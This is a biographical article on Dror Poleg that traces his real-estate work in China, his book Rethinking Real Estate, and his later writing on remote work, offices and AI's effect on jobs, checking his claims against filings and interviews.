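# Dror Poleg's career, from commercial property to writing on AI, work and uncertainty

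## Education and property career in China

Dror Poleg is an author, speaker and newsletter writer in New York who covers how technology affects work, cities and markets. He grew up in Israel, studied in Australia and worked for a property developer in China before he began to write for a living. His first book, *Rethinking Real Estate* (2019), was about buildings. He now writes mainly about artificial intelligence and jobs, and his newsletter has more than 30,000 readers, according to his website. He has drawn interest partly for an argument against the usual fear of mass unemployment. Andrew Keen summarized it for his podcast audience in *AI Is Too Busy to Take Your Job*: AI consumes so much energy that society will reserve computing power for critical tasks and leave much other work to people. Poleg's next book, *All Swans Are Black*, is due from Pan Macmillan in 2027.

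The best source for the dates of Poleg's early career is the annual report of China New Media Corp., a small Chinese advertising company on whose board he sat. The report, *Form 10-K* (2010), was filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and contains a short biography of each director. Poleg presumably supplied his own entry, but the company was legally responsible for its accuracy under securities law, and it lists employers and months that his later biographies omit. The story behind the dates comes from a long interview in Paul Millerd's *The Office-Based Reality is Over*, an episode of a podcast about unconventional careers recorded in about 2023.

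### Training and the title of economic historian

Poleg first saw Australia on the long trip that many Israelis take after military service. He told Millerd that he went home, saved money by working in construction, returned to Australia on a student visa and finished his degree in two years, at 24. The degree was a Bachelor of Arts in media and communications from Swinburne University in Melbourne. He does not give the year he graduated, but about 2004 would fit, since he left the army a few weeks before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

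He also holds a master's degree in economic history from the London School of Economics (LSE), according to his website, his Informa Connect speaker profile and his client page at Aevitas Creative Management, his literary agency. None of the three gives a date. In October 2010, China New Media Corp. listed only his Swinburne degree, which suggests that he earned the master's later. A longer biography on the bookseller WOB's site also lists the French business school INSEAD under "formal training". The profile site me.sh identifies the course as a Certificate in Finance for Executives, which would make it a short program for working managers rather than a degree, but the profile reads as machine-written and is weak evidence on its own.

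Poleg calls himself an economic historian, a title that appears to rest on his master's degree from the LSE. Millerd linked the title to that program in the interview, and Poleg did not dispute this. Economic historians ordinarily study past economies through archives and statistics, usually from a university post. In *Recording*, Poleg introduced himself as an economic historian "focused on the evolution of work cities and buildings", which describes someone who writes about the present with historical training.

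None of these biographies mentions a doctorate or an academic appointment. The universities they name hosted him as a guest. Informa Connect is careful to say that he has "taught and spoken at events by" the University of Zurich, the Harvard Graduate School of Design, the Wharton School and others. The literary agency shortens this to "taught and spoken at", and me.sh describes him as lecturing at esteemed institutions. A reader who saw only the me.sh version could easily take him for a professor.

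### Kardan and GTC Real Estate China

Poleg arrived in China without a job. He first stayed near Guangzhou, where a friend's family had a factory, and then went to Beijing. There he wrote for a group blog, met people who worked in online media and became involved with a local advertising agency, almost certainly the Standards Group named in the SEC filing. Many of the agency's clients were large developers, property investors and retailers. By his account, they soon asked him for help that the agency did not sell, such as looking at a piece of land, going with them to the bank to help explain a project, or finding them staff.

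The table gives the posts that China New Media Corp. reported in October 2010, at which point he still held the open-ended ones.

| Period | Post | Organization |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 to May 2007 | Online operations manager | Standards Group, an advertising and marketing agency |
| From March 2007 | Founder and director | Dror Poleg & Company Ltd., a consultancy |
| August 2007 to August 2010 | China marketing director | Kardan N.V. |
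| From August 2007 | Marketing director, then vice president of leasing and marketing | GTC Real Estate China |
| From June 2010 | Independent director | China New Media Corp. |

The Kardan and GTC entries probably describe one job with two titles. Kardan, a Dutch investment group listed in Amsterdam and Tel Aviv, owned the developer GTC Real Estate China through an intermediate company. Poleg remembers the firm as officially Dutch with many Israeli shareholders. He told Millerd that he was about the fifth person to join and that it had some 400 employees across several subsidiaries when he left.

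In July 2008, eleven months after Poleg started, the Israeli business newspaper Globes covered a presentation by GTC China's chief executive, Erez Applerot. *Kardan unit plans Chinese expansion* (2008) reported that the company and its partners were building 21,247 apartments in five projects, along with a 50,000-square-meter shopping mall, at sites in Changzhou, Chengdu, Shenyang and Xian. Applerot said the company preferred second- and third-tier cities, with three to ten million residents each, because it expected better returns there than in Beijing or Shanghai. He said private ownership of apartments in China was only ten years old. The company had already sold 5,000 of the apartments under construction.

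This is a lot of building for a firm that, if Poleg remembers correctly, had five employees the previous summer. The ownership structure may explain how a small head office could have had such a large program under way. GTC China held 45% to 75% of each project and developed all of them with Chinese and Hong Kong partners. Poleg's recollection that "we built tens of thousands of apartments" within a few years fits the newspaper's figure if "we" includes the company's partners.

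GTC China kept expanding during the financial crisis. In December 2008 it won a tender for a plot in the old port of Dalian, in northeast China, with rights to build about 292,000 square meters of homes and shops. Globes' *Kardan NV expands China real estate operations* put the expected cost at about €315 million, including €90 million for land. Applerot said the crisis had improved the terms considerably. The crisis had also reduced Kardan's share price by 86.8% since January.

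Poleg's job was to find buyers and tenants for the buildings. A developer in China typically sells apartments before they are finished and uses the buyers' money to help pay for construction, so marketing directly affects whether a project can proceed. Developers usually keep their malls and earn rent from them. The head of leasing decides which shops should go where, persuades retailers to come and negotiates their terms. Rent in a mall is often a share of the tenant's sales, known as turnover rent, and small differences in that share add up over a long lease. For a shop that sells 10 million yuan of goods a year, the difference between 2% and 2.2% is 20,000 yuan annually.

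Poleg used that example when he explained to Millerd why he gave the work up. He asked himself whether he had been given his talents to make someone cry over 2% or 2.2% of turnover. Other parts of the job suited him better. He visited cities to judge whether they were right for investment, watched how people there behaved, and advised on the design of apartments, malls and offices for them. He compares this to the work of an anthropologist. In his later books and essays, he also starts from how people use a place and then asks what that makes it worth.

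Kardan's best-known mall in China was probably the Galleria in Chengdu. *Why a European Developer Took to the Streets of China*, a sponsored article in Mingtiandi, attributes the mall's success to close research on the neighborhood and to design, brands and marketing chosen to suit local residents. Those were Poleg's fields, and the approach resembles the one he describes. But the article's account of the mall does not mention him, and Kardan kept the property until 2014, so there is no good basis for crediting him with its success.

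The biography at WOB makes much larger claims. It says that over two decades Poleg "participated in developing over 30 million square feet" of commercial and residential space and "oversaw the expansion of a $3 billion property portfolio". It also says he took part in hundreds of negotiations and projects involving companies such as BlackRock, China Construction Bank, Zara, H&M, Uniqlo and LVMH. The list of names is at least plausible for someone in his position, since new malls need fashion chains as tenants.

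The first number is close to the total for Kardan's Chinese property activities, which Globes reported in December 2008 as 2.9 million square meters, or about 31 million square feet. This suggests that Poleg's figure is the company's total, including space that had not yet been built at the time. If so, "participated in" is fair wording, but the figure measures the size of his employer's business.

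The $3 billion figure is harder to check. Applying the Dalian budget of about €1,080 per square meter to all 2.9 million square meters gives roughly €3.1 billion. Dalian may have been more expensive than the other sites, and Kardan owned only part of each project, so this rough estimate shows only that a portfolio of that size is believable for the group. It does not show that Poleg "oversaw" the portfolio's expansion. Applerot ran the company, and a vice president of leasing and marketing would normally have a strong say in what to build without controlling the capital.

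### The board seat at China New Media

In June 2010, while still at GTC, Poleg joined the board of China New Media Corp. as an independent director, with no management role or other significant tie to the company. The business sold outdoor advertising in Dalian and nearby cities. It had 139 full-time employees, displays on 764 bus and taxi shelters, and advertisements on 335 buses. It had entered the American stock market through a reverse merger, in which a private company takes over a dormant public one and inherits its registration. Its shares traded on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation service for small companies outside the main exchanges.

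China New Media Corp.'s *Form 8-K* (2010), which announced Poleg's appointment, lists him as chairman of the nomination committee, paid $15,000 a year. According to the company's annual report four months later, however, the board had no standing committees, and the basic director's fee was $10,000, with another $5,000 reserved for committee chairs. The founder, Guojun Wang, had been the only director for almost the entire fiscal year, until June, and the enlarged board first met in August.

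Poleg owned no shares in the company. He stayed on the board after it became V Media Corp. in July 2012, and after two colleagues resigned that September he was the only independent director left. By October 2014 he had also left, and the board consisted of Wang and his wife. His directorship shows that a Chinese company seeking American investors saw some value in his name and experience. It is also the source of the dated record of his career, but it reveals very little about what he contributed.

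### Founder, private-equity executive, parliamentary adviser

Poleg's current biography also describes him as a former tech and private-equity executive, a startup founder, an investor and a parliamentary adviser. It gives no organization or date for any of these roles, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Poleg's startup is the best attested of his ventures. He told Millerd that after leaving real estate he built a location-based social network for people who had just arrived somewhere and wanted to join a conversation with others within walking distance. He did not name it, but dated it to seven or eight years before the interview, around 2015 or 2016. It failed, and the only people who showed an interest worked in property and wanted an app to connect the occupants of a coworking space, an apartment building, a stadium or a campus. Poleg discussed the failure again on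 another podcast, and the episode notes in Alto's *About Dror Poleg* describe it as the point when he returned to research. He had also founded the 2007 consultancy and later started an online course called Hype-Free Crypto, so "founder" is accurate, although only the failed social network sounds like a technology startup.

"Private-equity executive" is more doubtful. A private-equity firm raises money from investors, buys stakes in assets that do not trade on an exchange, and aims to sell them at a profit. The property employers in his dated record are Kardan and its subsidiaries, a publicly traded group that developed buildings. GTC China's work was similar in that it took partial stakes in projects alongside partners, and people in real estate use the term loosely. He may also have worked for an investment fund after GTC. The years between late 2010 and the startup are the least documented,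 and they probably include the LSE degree. The same doubts apply to Informa Connect's description of "two decades of hands-on experience in private equity and tech". His documented property employment lasted a little over three years, from August 2007 to October 2010, although he certainly worked with property clients before that and may well have stayed longer.

The only evidence that Poleg was a "parliamentary adviser" is the phrase itself, which appears on his own site and in the introductions by Millerd and Alto without a parliament, a politician or a year. He may well have done the work, but the phrase reveals nothing about his views on policy.

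The response to the failed app persuaded Poleg that it is better to reinvent oneself with "ingredients that you already have", which in his case were property, technology and writing. He spent a few weeks in Thailand writing about how technology would change the use and value of buildings, then published the result online as a long slide deck, followed by short articles. People in the industry began contacting him, and advising them became his job before he had decided to make it one.

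## Rethinking Real Estate and the advisory work around it

### Slides and essays, 2016 to 2018

The slide deck *Don't Think of a Building* turned Poleg into an adviser. He first published it in late 2016 and updated it in January 2017. In it he argued that landlords had long been protected from competition because good locations were scarce, few people had the money or information to compete, and tenants found it costly to move. He thought technology was weakening all three protections. People who can work anywhere care less about a central address, online platforms let small investors buy a share of a property, and booking apps let customers rent a room for half an hour. He expected profits to go to companies that take large spaces "wholesale" and let them out in smaller pieces for shorter periods.

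Most of the deck consists of examples. Breather rented out private rooms in big cities for 30 minutes or longer. Spacious turned restaurants into shared workspaces when they weren't serving meals. Ziferblat, a café company, charged customers five pence for each minute they stayed and gave them everything else for free. These examples show that entrepreneurs were trying new ways to sell space, but not that customers would pay enough to cover its cost.

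Poleg then wrote a series of essays for his website. In *No Rent*, he considered how a landlord could make money without charging rent. Many websites let visitors in free and earn money from advertising, paid upgrades or commissions for referring customers to other companies. Poleg argued that buildings could do the same once cameras and sensors recorded visitors as closely as websites do. His main example was WeWork, which leased office space from landlords and rented it out again by the desk or room. He wrote that it earned "significant income" from advertisers who promoted products in its offices, as well as commissions for referring members to health insurers. He gave no figures, so the essay does not show that such income could replace rent. It also includes a claim, which has no accepted scientific basis, that software can infer a visitor's IQ from camera images. Poleg did see the drawback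 for visitors, and ended by suggesting that people might one day pay rent to avoid tracking and advertisements.

Poleg wrote *Is Starbucks is a Coworking & Toilet Operator?* [sic] in May 2018, a few weeks after a Starbucks manager called the police about two visitors who wanted to use the bathroom without buying anything. The company had just responded by opening its bathrooms to everyone. Poleg proposed that Starbucks also let people book and pay for a table, the wifi or a bathroom, while customers who bought coffee would still get them free. He compared this to Apple opening a music store after it noticed iPod owners copying songs illegally. He argued that a clear price list would also prevent discrimination, because employees would no longer have to decide who could stay.

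Anyone can already get a table at Starbucks for the price of the cheapest drink, so a separate fee would have to be lower or buy something better, such as a guaranteed seat. Poleg suggested that Starbucks talk to Spacious, which already sold something similar. In May 2020 he added a note that WeWork had bought Spacious and then closed it after failing to go public.

Poleg's essays found readers in the property industry. The interviewer for CREtech's *PropTalk*, published on a property-technology trade site, became a fan through a two-part series from November 2017 on how technology undermines the value of buildings and why private-equity funds were buying into technology companies.

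### The argument of the book

Palgrave Macmillan published *Rethinking Real Estate* as an ebook on October 31, 2019, and in hardcover on November 13, according to the publisher's page for the book. Library catalogs and academic citations give the year as 2020 because that is the copyright date. The book has 22 chapters, most of them in four sections on shops, offices, housing and lodging, and industrial property.

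The book expands the deck's list of weakened defenses to ten, which Poleg calls the industry's "ten plagues". He explained the idea in *Rethinking Real Estate*, a December 2019 interview with Gridium, a company that makes software for buildings. Fifty years ago, a developer could learn where the city planned to build a subway station, buy the land above it and open a department store. Everyone who came out of the station would pass through the store, and the zoning plan showed how many other shops could open nearby. Now many of those customers shop online or travel by scooter and shared car, and a competitor can sell from a storage building that doesn't appear as a shop in any zoning plan, so the advantage the owner paid for may not last as long as the building.

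Poleg concluded that owners would have to run buildings as businesses, with particular customers in mind. He drew on Michael Porter, a Harvard Business School professor who distinguishes doing the same things better than competitors from choosing to do different things. A landlord who leases space a little faster or maintains the elevators more cheaply is doing the same things better, and other landlords can soon copy those improvements. A building designed and staffed for one type of tenant is harder to copy, but it will put other tenants off.

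Poleg started the book with shops because readers already accepted that shops were in trouble. He discussed the book at length with Chris Rising, an office landlord, on the podcast The Real Market With Chris Rising (*Ep. 35 Dror Poleg*, 2020). He described the American mall as a product of mass manufacturing and mass advertising, with the same stores selling the same goods in hundreds of places. He was more interested in nineteenth-century department stores, which people visited to see new inventions and spend time in comfortable rooms. He thought physical shops would again need to offer things that customers could not get elsewhere. He also suggested that mall owners provide delivery and storefronts to small online brands, so that they would not have to build everything again in each new city.

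Poleg expected office landlords to need brands and services, as hotels do. The chapter *Forces Reshaping Supply of Office Space* contrasts the standardized way three large landlords describe themselves with the blog post that the founders of WeWork's parent company used to describe theirs. Investors valued that company at $47 billion in July 2019, but by the time the book came out, its planned share sale had collapsed and it had lost most of that value. Poleg told Gridium that WeWork had still been useful because it had frightened large landlords into taking new competitors seriously.

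Technology was also making housing and hotels less distinct. Poleg told Rising about a building in downtown Manhattan that began as offices 140 years earlier, became apartments, and then a hotel run by Sonder, which rents out furnished rooms and apartments. The building's commercial zoning made the last change easier, and Sonder could find guests within months. Poleg also admired the hotel chain citizenM, which concentrated on a good bed and a strong shower and left out almost everything else.

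Poleg's most unusual argument was that warehouses and factories might be the least secure type of property. Investors liked them because they had large tenants on long leases and needed little attention. Trucks had once let factories move away from railways and ports, and when factories began to appear near suburban homes, residents demanded zoning laws. Drones and robots could similarly let goods move without highways. A warehouse whose only advantage was the highway beside it could then lose its tenants to a site closer to the city. Robots would also let developers build four stories where they had previously built one, so competing supply could grow faster than an investor expected.

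Poleg also tried to explain why so much money was going into proptech, a term that covers both technology for designing, letting, running or trading buildings and the companies that sell it. He argued that pension funds and other large investors had more money than conventional investments could absorb at a good return, and that property was one of the few industries large enough to take it. He was loose with his figures, telling Gridium that about $15 billion had gone into the field "over the past few years" and, at around the same time, giving Rising the same figure for a single year.

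### What shorter leases do to value

Investors often value a building by dividing its annual income by the return they require, known as the yield or capitalization rate. In an illustrative example that is not Poleg's, an office building earns $100 a year after costs. If investors accept a yield of 5%, they will pay $2,000 for it. If shorter leases make the income less certain and investors demand 6%, they will pay about $1,667, a sixth less, even though the building still earns $100 a year.

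Poleg told Rising that office income would become more volatile and yields would rise, but that offices were probably becoming more valuable. Values can rise along with yields only if income grows. The building in the example would need to earn more than $120 a year, after paying for any new staff and services, to be worth more than before. Poleg's hopes for landlords depend on this extra income, which is much less certain than the rise in risk.

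Rising recommended the book warmly but pointed out that it did not discuss how owners finance offices and malls. He would have liked to offer three-year leases, but his lender would not give him $100 a square foot to prepare the space for such a short lease. That cost works out to $10 a square foot per year before interest over ten years, but about $33 over three. WeWork had got around the problem by signing the long lease itself and taking the risk that its own customers would leave.

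Poleg replied that tenants would still want flexibility if WeWork disappeared, and that the risk would then pass to the landlord. He added that banks often refuse to finance a hotel until a known brand agrees to run it, and could come to treat offices similarly. This is a fair point about demand, but it leaves open who would pay to prepare the space in the meantime. Borrowing also makes a fall in value more dangerous. If the owner in the example had a $1,200 loan, the owner's share would drop from $800 to about $467, a loss of more than 40%.

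### The award and the reviews

The "award-winning" in Poleg's biographies refers to the Gold Award that *Rethinking Real Estate* won in the Robert Bruss Real Estate Book Awards. The National Association of Real Estate Editors (NAREE) announced it in December 2020, in a competition for books published in 2019. Authors enter their own books, and the field is broad. The silver award went to a guide to buying and renovating rental homes, and the bronze to a book about living in small houses. The three judges were experienced journalists and editors. One called the book "easy-to-read, yet highly technical" and praised its strategies to "identify risks and take advantage of emerging opportunities", but that praise repeats the publisher's description almost word for word.

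Detailed independent reviews are hard to find. The law firm CMS called the book "narrowly ahead of its time" in *A new divide for offices* (2021), but only to introduce the results of its own survey. Rising's interview is more useful, since he had read the book closely and disagreed with parts of it as a landlord. The publisher's page has seven endorsements, three of them from people at companies that were Poleg's clients (AvalonBay Communities, British Land and Cushman & Wakefield).

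### Clients and the Urban Land Institute

By late November 2019, Poleg's client list also included Dubai Holding, a large investment group, and several trade bodies, according to The Real Estate Innovators' *Rethinking Real Estate with Author Dror Poleg* (2019). British Land owns offices and shops in the United Kingdom, AvalonBay owns apartments in the United States, and Cushman & Wakefield is a property broker. The startups included Breather and Bumblebee Spaces, and the publisher's page also lists Venn. These lists presumably come from Poleg and do not distinguish a long consulting project from a single speech. Other evidence supports some of the relationships. For example, he spoke at a Cushman & Wakefield event in London in April 2017, where he recorded *Dislocation*, a talk on urban housing.

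One piece of Poleg's work for a client survives in full. In May 2019 he presented *New Abundance, New Scarcity* to the National Multifamily Housing Council, which represents American apartment owners. He told them that landlords were becoming "datalords", because locks, cameras, sensors and apps now collected information about tenants, and he warned that this data was also a "time bomb". He then drew a "smiling curve", a graph on which the highest value lies at the two ends of an industry's chain of activities. He put software and creative design at one end, services and customer relationships at the other, and the building and its owner at the bottom, where value was lowest.

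Poleg was therefore advising companies in the market he wrote about. His 2017 deck presents Breather as a model of how to earn high returns from conveniently located rooms that passersby would not notice. Breather was a client by 2019, although he may have had no business with it when he made the deck. He was still willing to criticize a client's work, and the book uses a model from NAIOP, a developers' association on his client list, as an example of forecasting that needs rethinking. His clients also had conflicting interests, since some of the startups hoped to take business from the landlords. But landlords and startups alike are more likely to hire an adviser on disruption if they believe that disruption is large and close.

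Poleg also co-chaired the Technology and Innovation Council of the Urban Land Institute (ULI) in New York. ULI is a nonprofit membership organization for people who work in property and land use, and in each of its local councils members discuss a particular subject. The post gave him standing among the people he wanted to reach. He held it by the time the book appeared, and CMS still described him as co-chair in July 2021.

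Clients were also paying for his experience, which he described to Rising more fully than his biographies do. He said that after his master's degree in London, he returned to the same developer in China and spent another five years buying and selling projects. He had also worked in the office of a member of parliament while studying in Australia, first as an intern and then in a paid job, which is probably what "parliamentary adviser" means.

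### Did the book predict the office crisis?

On the *Books by Dror Poleg* page of his website, Poleg now describes the book as the one that "predicted the office crisis and the impact of remote work and AI". His biography on the same site uses the milder word "anticipated", which is closer to the record.

The book did question whether economic growth would continue to fill offices, in passages Poleg quotes in a later essay, *AI, Remote, and Office Demand*. In NAIOP's model, jobs in finance and demand for office space were very strongly related from 1988 to 2014, but Poleg doubted that this would last. Goldman Sachs had cut the traders who handled large clients' stock orders at its New York headquarters from 600 to two, and he thought other routine office work could follow. He wrote that technology might greatly increase economic activity while reducing the total demand for offices.

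The outcome was similar to that forecast. After the pandemic, employment reached new highs while income from office rents continued to fall. But his example was automation, and he acknowledges in the essay that it had looked closer in 2019 than it turned out to be. Remote work reduced office income first. He had written about that too. The 2017 deck described companies with hundreds of employees and no central office, and the 2019 presentation noted that 70% of organizations allowed some work from home. In his interviews about the book, however, he treated remote work as one force among several.

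His predictions about where people would want to be were less accurate. In December 2019 he told Gridium that city centers would become denser and more walkable, that remote areas with clean air and space would gain, and that the inner suburbs might suffer. Around the same time, in an interview released in January 2020, he told Rising that most offices and apartments were "pretty safe where they are", and that industrial property faced a much bigger disruption over the next five to fifteen years. McKinsey's *Empty spaces and hybrid places* later found that office attendance had settled 30% below its earlier level. New York's urban core lost 5% of its population between mid-2020 and mid-2022, and San Francisco's lost 7%.

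Gridium also asked him to predict what people would be talking about in December 2020. Poleg joked that Airbnb's IPO would have gone even worse than WeWork's, and said more seriously that he struggled to see how the company could keep its $35 billion valuation. Airbnb went public that month and ended its first day of trading worth more than twice that.

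## From empty offices to artificial intelligence, 2020 to 2024

### Offices after the lockdowns

The first Covid-19 lockdowns emptied offices a few months after Poleg had called most of them safe. In a May 2020 interview with the property news site The Real Deal, he and his business partner, Antony Slumbers, returned to his comparison of offices with hotels. The interview also made a newer point, that demand would suffer a "huge blow" if a fifth of office workers kept working from home. Atlantic Yards Report, a Brooklyn development blog, used that point for its headline, *If at least 20% of office workers decide to keep working from* (2020).

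Poleg developed the idea in The New York Times in January 2021, in an article that HR Asia reprinted as *The future of offices when workers have a choice*. He expected total demand for offices to fall moderately and its location to shift a great deal. Someone in Brooklyn or Queens who used to commute to Manhattan might now spend several days a week in a shared workspace ten minutes' walk from home. Companies were already hesitating over leases. Renewals had risen from 29% to 51% of leasing activity, and leases were getting shorter, according to figures from the property consultancy JLL in the long extract that Low (2021) posted in *As Companies Rethink Post Pandemic Space Needs, Office Market Will Evolve*.

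He warned landlords not to take comfort in the word "moderate". Less than 12% of retail activity had moved online over two decades and total sales had kept growing, yet tens of thousands of American stores had closed. He thought offices would change less completely than shops but faster, and that the office industry was less prepared.

### A few people can serve a whole market

By the end of August 2021, Poleg had turned from writing about buildings to writing about pay. In *The winners of remote work*, he argued in The New York Times that jobs that can be done from anywhere would make incomes more unequal. He started from a 1981 paper by the economist Sherwin Rosen, "The Economics of Superstars". Before recording and broadcasting, a singer could earn only from the people in the hall. Afterwards, an hour of a singer's work could reach the whole country, so most listeners could choose the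 same few stars, who took a growing share of the money.

Poleg argued that the same was now happening to teachers. A few instructors had earned millions from recorded courses on the learning platform Udemy, while most earned far less. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, told Poleg that when teaching went online, the business school asked him to raise his class from 160 students, the capacity of its largest room, to 280. That left 120 fewer students for his colleagues to teach.

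His most striking example was Peloton, which sells exercise bikes and streams classes to them. At the end of 2020 it had about four million members, as many as all the gyms in New York State combined. The state's fitness industry employed 86,000 people, while Peloton served its members with several dozen instructors, some of whom earned more than $500,000. Poleg wrote that these instructors could live anywhere.

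The technology writer Ed Zitron attacked this example in a furious reply, *Remote Work Has Inequality Problems, But That Doesn't Make The Office Superior*. He pointed out that Peloton's instructors have to go to a studio to film. Only the customers are remote in this case, since the instructors had taught from home just briefly, early in the pandemic.

Zitron's objection points to a gap in Poleg's argument, which combines two changes that affect pay differently. Streaming lets one instructor serve thousands of extra customers, which is Rosen's effect. Remote hiring gives an employer more applicants to choose from, but each programmer hired still fills only one job. Competition from cheaper cities may push down the pay of ordinary programmers, and the best ones may get better offers, but neither effect lets one programmer replace a thousand others. That would require the programmer's work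 to reach more customers, which software made possible long before people worked from home.

Poleg also expected luck to matter more, because a larger pool of applicants makes selection noisier. Zitron replied that office hiring already depended on chance and introductions, and that an office job in a big city favors people who can afford to move there and wait for their first month's wages. Poleg did not deny that remote work helps those who cannot. On his own website, he quoted the line that remote work would bring "a higher ceiling, but a lower floor as well".

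Poleg suggested another mechanism in a February 2022 Twitter thread, which Berger (2022) reported for Fortune in *The death of offices and the rise of remote work*. He argued that offices compress pay because it is hard to give one programmer 20 times as much as the person at the next desk, and that they hide differences in output because managers credit people for being present. This is plausible, and it would apply to programmers as well as teachers. But the thread included no pay data, and companies without offices still have pay scales and employees who compare salaries.

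### The newsletter and the book it was meant to produce

Poleg's archive lists 62 posts from mid-March to the end of 2023, more than one a week, but only 14 for all of 2024. Most went to everyone on the mailing list, and premium subscribers paid for additional material. He also released audio versions of some essays as a podcast. The readership figure on his website was more than 35,000 in 2025 and more than 30,000 in November 2026. The drop may be due to readers leaving or to his removing inactive addresses from the list.

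The premium material was mainly a book in progress called *After Office*, which Poleg described in *After Offices* (2023), an interview with FlexOS, a company that writes about hybrid work. Farms once determined how most people lived, then factories did, and then offices. Commuters shape city centers, schools train children to sit still and follow a timetable, and pension funds rely on office rents. The book would cover what happens to all of these when offices still exist but no longer dominate, as has already happened to farms and factories. Poleg expected city centers to become places where people choose to live, with shops and culture good enough to attract them even if they don't work nearby.

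Poleg sent subscribers installments on subjects including suburbs, aging millennials and housing. In two further sections, in August 2023, he asked who would win and lose from distributed work, in which people work from many places instead of sharing an office. He looked for answers in the earlier globalization and automation of factory jobs.

On September 28, 2023, Poleg told subscribers that he had spent weeks rereading the draft of *After Office* and about 150 of his other short pieces, and now had a clearer idea of where the book was going. This was his last post with *After Office* in its title. In February 2025 he was promoting an "upcoming book" without naming it, and his book *All Swans Are Black* is now due in 2027. He seems to have set *After Office* aside or absorbed it into the new book, although he may never have announced either.

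Meanwhile, AI was becoming the newsletter's main subject. In March 2023 Poleg published a conversation with ChatGPT about the future of offices and began to advertise a two-week live course on AI. By July he was promoting a new cohort of the course Practical AI, with lessons on marketing, financial analysis and business automation, at hours that suited both the United States and Asia-Pacific. He also continued to give talks. In October 2024 he wrote in *Dror Poleg's Newsletter Archive* that he had been to eight cities since July, including Bogota and Athens, and he gave a keynote at MIT that autumn. Broadcasters still invited him mainly to discuss offices. In 2023 he was a guest on WBUR's *How remote work is shaping post-COVID commercial real estate* alongside San Francisco's chief economist. The course and the talks gave him a financial interest in AI being an urgent subject, much as his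 consulting had with proptech.

### Why remote work might help AI

Poleg connected his work on offices to AI in *AI and Remote Work*, published on May 2, 2023, where he argued that the pandemic had made office jobs easier to automate. At the height of the 2020 lockdowns, Americans did about 60% of paid workdays from home, and three years later the share was settling at 25% to 30%. People who work apart keep different hours, so they exchange finished pieces of work instead of talking things through, and managers judge those pieces. The work and the discussion around it end up in documents, chat histories and recorded meetings. A program that reads and writes text can then take over one piece without anyone redesigning the rest of the job. He told FlexOS that it would have been much harder for a chatbot to join a conversation in a meeting room.

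Customer support was his main example. Banks and phone companies had moved many conversations from phone calls to written chat, and customers often could not tell whether a person or a program was answering. He cited a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that had negotiated a $100 refund from the cable company Comcast. He also cited an experiment in which medical professionals graded answers to questions from an online forum and preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of physicians for both quality and empathy.

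These cases support the claim that AI can do work that already consists of text, but they provide little evidence about remote work. By Poleg's own account, companies introduced chat so that one employee could handle several customers at once, which is useful wherever the employee works. Office workers also use Slack and Google Docs. Remote work probably strengthened the habit of putting everything in writing, but to show that it sped up automation, Poleg would have needed to compare companies that do similar work but have different office policies.

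He also argued the reverse, that better AI made remote work more attractive. His evidence was Meta's realistic avatars, which people could create from a smartphone scan. He told FlexOS that the two trends would reinforce each other for ten years. When the interviewer noted that the head of OpenAI wanted startups to work in person, Poleg thought that made sense for a small, excited team. But he said a company with 5,000 or 10,000 employees would find it very expensive to hire in only one city.

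### Paying people to do what they like

Later that month Poleg published a post titled *How scalable is your job?* Work is scalable if its output can reach many more customers at little extra cost, like a recorded course but unlike a haircut. If AI lets people in scalable jobs reach still more customers, a small group could produce much of what everyone else buys, and the others would need another source of income and something to do.

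Poleg had already offered an answer in March, in a post called *God, AI, and the Scalable Class*. He introduced it by writing that most people no longer needed to work, and that survival depended on convincing them that it was fine to do something else. In August, he went further in *Universal Basic Leisure*, saying that letting people do whatever they want "makes economic sense". By December, he was predicting in *Intelligence and Leisure-as-Work* that people would be paid to do so.

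The economic case follows most naturally from what he told FlexOS that summer. He said that ten factory workers produce ten times as much as one, but a thousand people trying to sing like Freddie Mercury do not add up to one Freddie Mercury, and nobody can identify the next Steve Jobs in advance. If a few unpredictable successes create most of the value, a society might benefit from letting a great many people try things, and people following their own interests will try a wider range of things than employees following instructions.

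Suppose, for example, that a fund pays 10,000 people $30,000 each for a year, or $300 million in total. If one of them creates something worth $1 billion, the program comes out ahead even if the other 9,999 produce nothing. But if each person's odds of such a success are one in 100,000, the expected value is only $100 million, and the program loses two-thirds of its money on average.

Nobody knows those odds. Recovering the money would also be difficult, because the value of a hit goes to the person who made it, the company that sells it and the customers who enjoy it. A fund that supported everyone would recover its costs only if it owned part of the result or could tax it. Investors in startups already bet on rare successes, but they choose whom to back and take shares in return. An employer has even less reason to pay for leisure, because it can wait for the winners to appear and then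 hire them.

Poleg's earlier reporting also gives a reason to doubt that people will be paid for doing what they like. He reported in his 2021 article that hundreds of teachers on Outschool, a marketplace for children's online classes, earned more than $100,000 a year. Most earned far less, partly, he wrote, because they treated teaching as a hobby. Doing what one likes may be good for people and occasionally very profitable, but markets are unlikely to pay most of them a living for it. A public program could, and supporters could defend it as a way to share the gains from technology. But that would be a political choice, which is a weaker basis for predicting that people will get paid.

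### The Atlantic article and San Francisco's offices

Poleg wrote about cities again in July 2024, in an article for The Atlantic. Extracts appear in Mesazona's *AS REAL AS EVER* (2024) under the title "The Urban Doom Loop Could Still Happen". The extracts have no byline, but Poleg announced the article the same day in *The Problem with Cities*, describing the same evidence. The phrase "doom loop" came from a September 2022 paper by three business school professors in New York, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2026). In a doom loop, empty offices lose value, so the city collects less tax and has to cut services, which drives away more residents and businesses and empties more offices.

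His main evidence was the failure of the NAIOP forecasting model, which he had already questioned in *Rethinking Real Estate*. The model had worked reasonably well since the early 1990s but failed from 2022 onward. It predicted that companies would take on 43 million more square feet than they gave up, but the actual figure was nearly 90% lower. The following year, they gave up more space than they leased.

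Besides the obvious explanation, remote work, Poleg reported a competing one from Joshua Harris, who helped develop the model. Harris told him that many companies were still planning for a recession that had not arrived. He thought remote work made this caution easier, because a company could now hire people before it had desks for them. If caution was the cause, offices would fill again when confidence returned, but a lasting change in where people work would keep them empty even in a boom. Poleg favored lasting change, citing payroll data from the company Gusto in which the average distance between home and workplace rose from about 10 miles in 2019 to 27 miles in 2023, though a small number of employees moving very far away can sharply raise such an average.

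A year earlier, Poleg had written that the link between employment and office rents might recover, at least for a while. He was less cautious when he announced the Atlantic article, saying that the relationship between economic activity and office demand had "changed forever".

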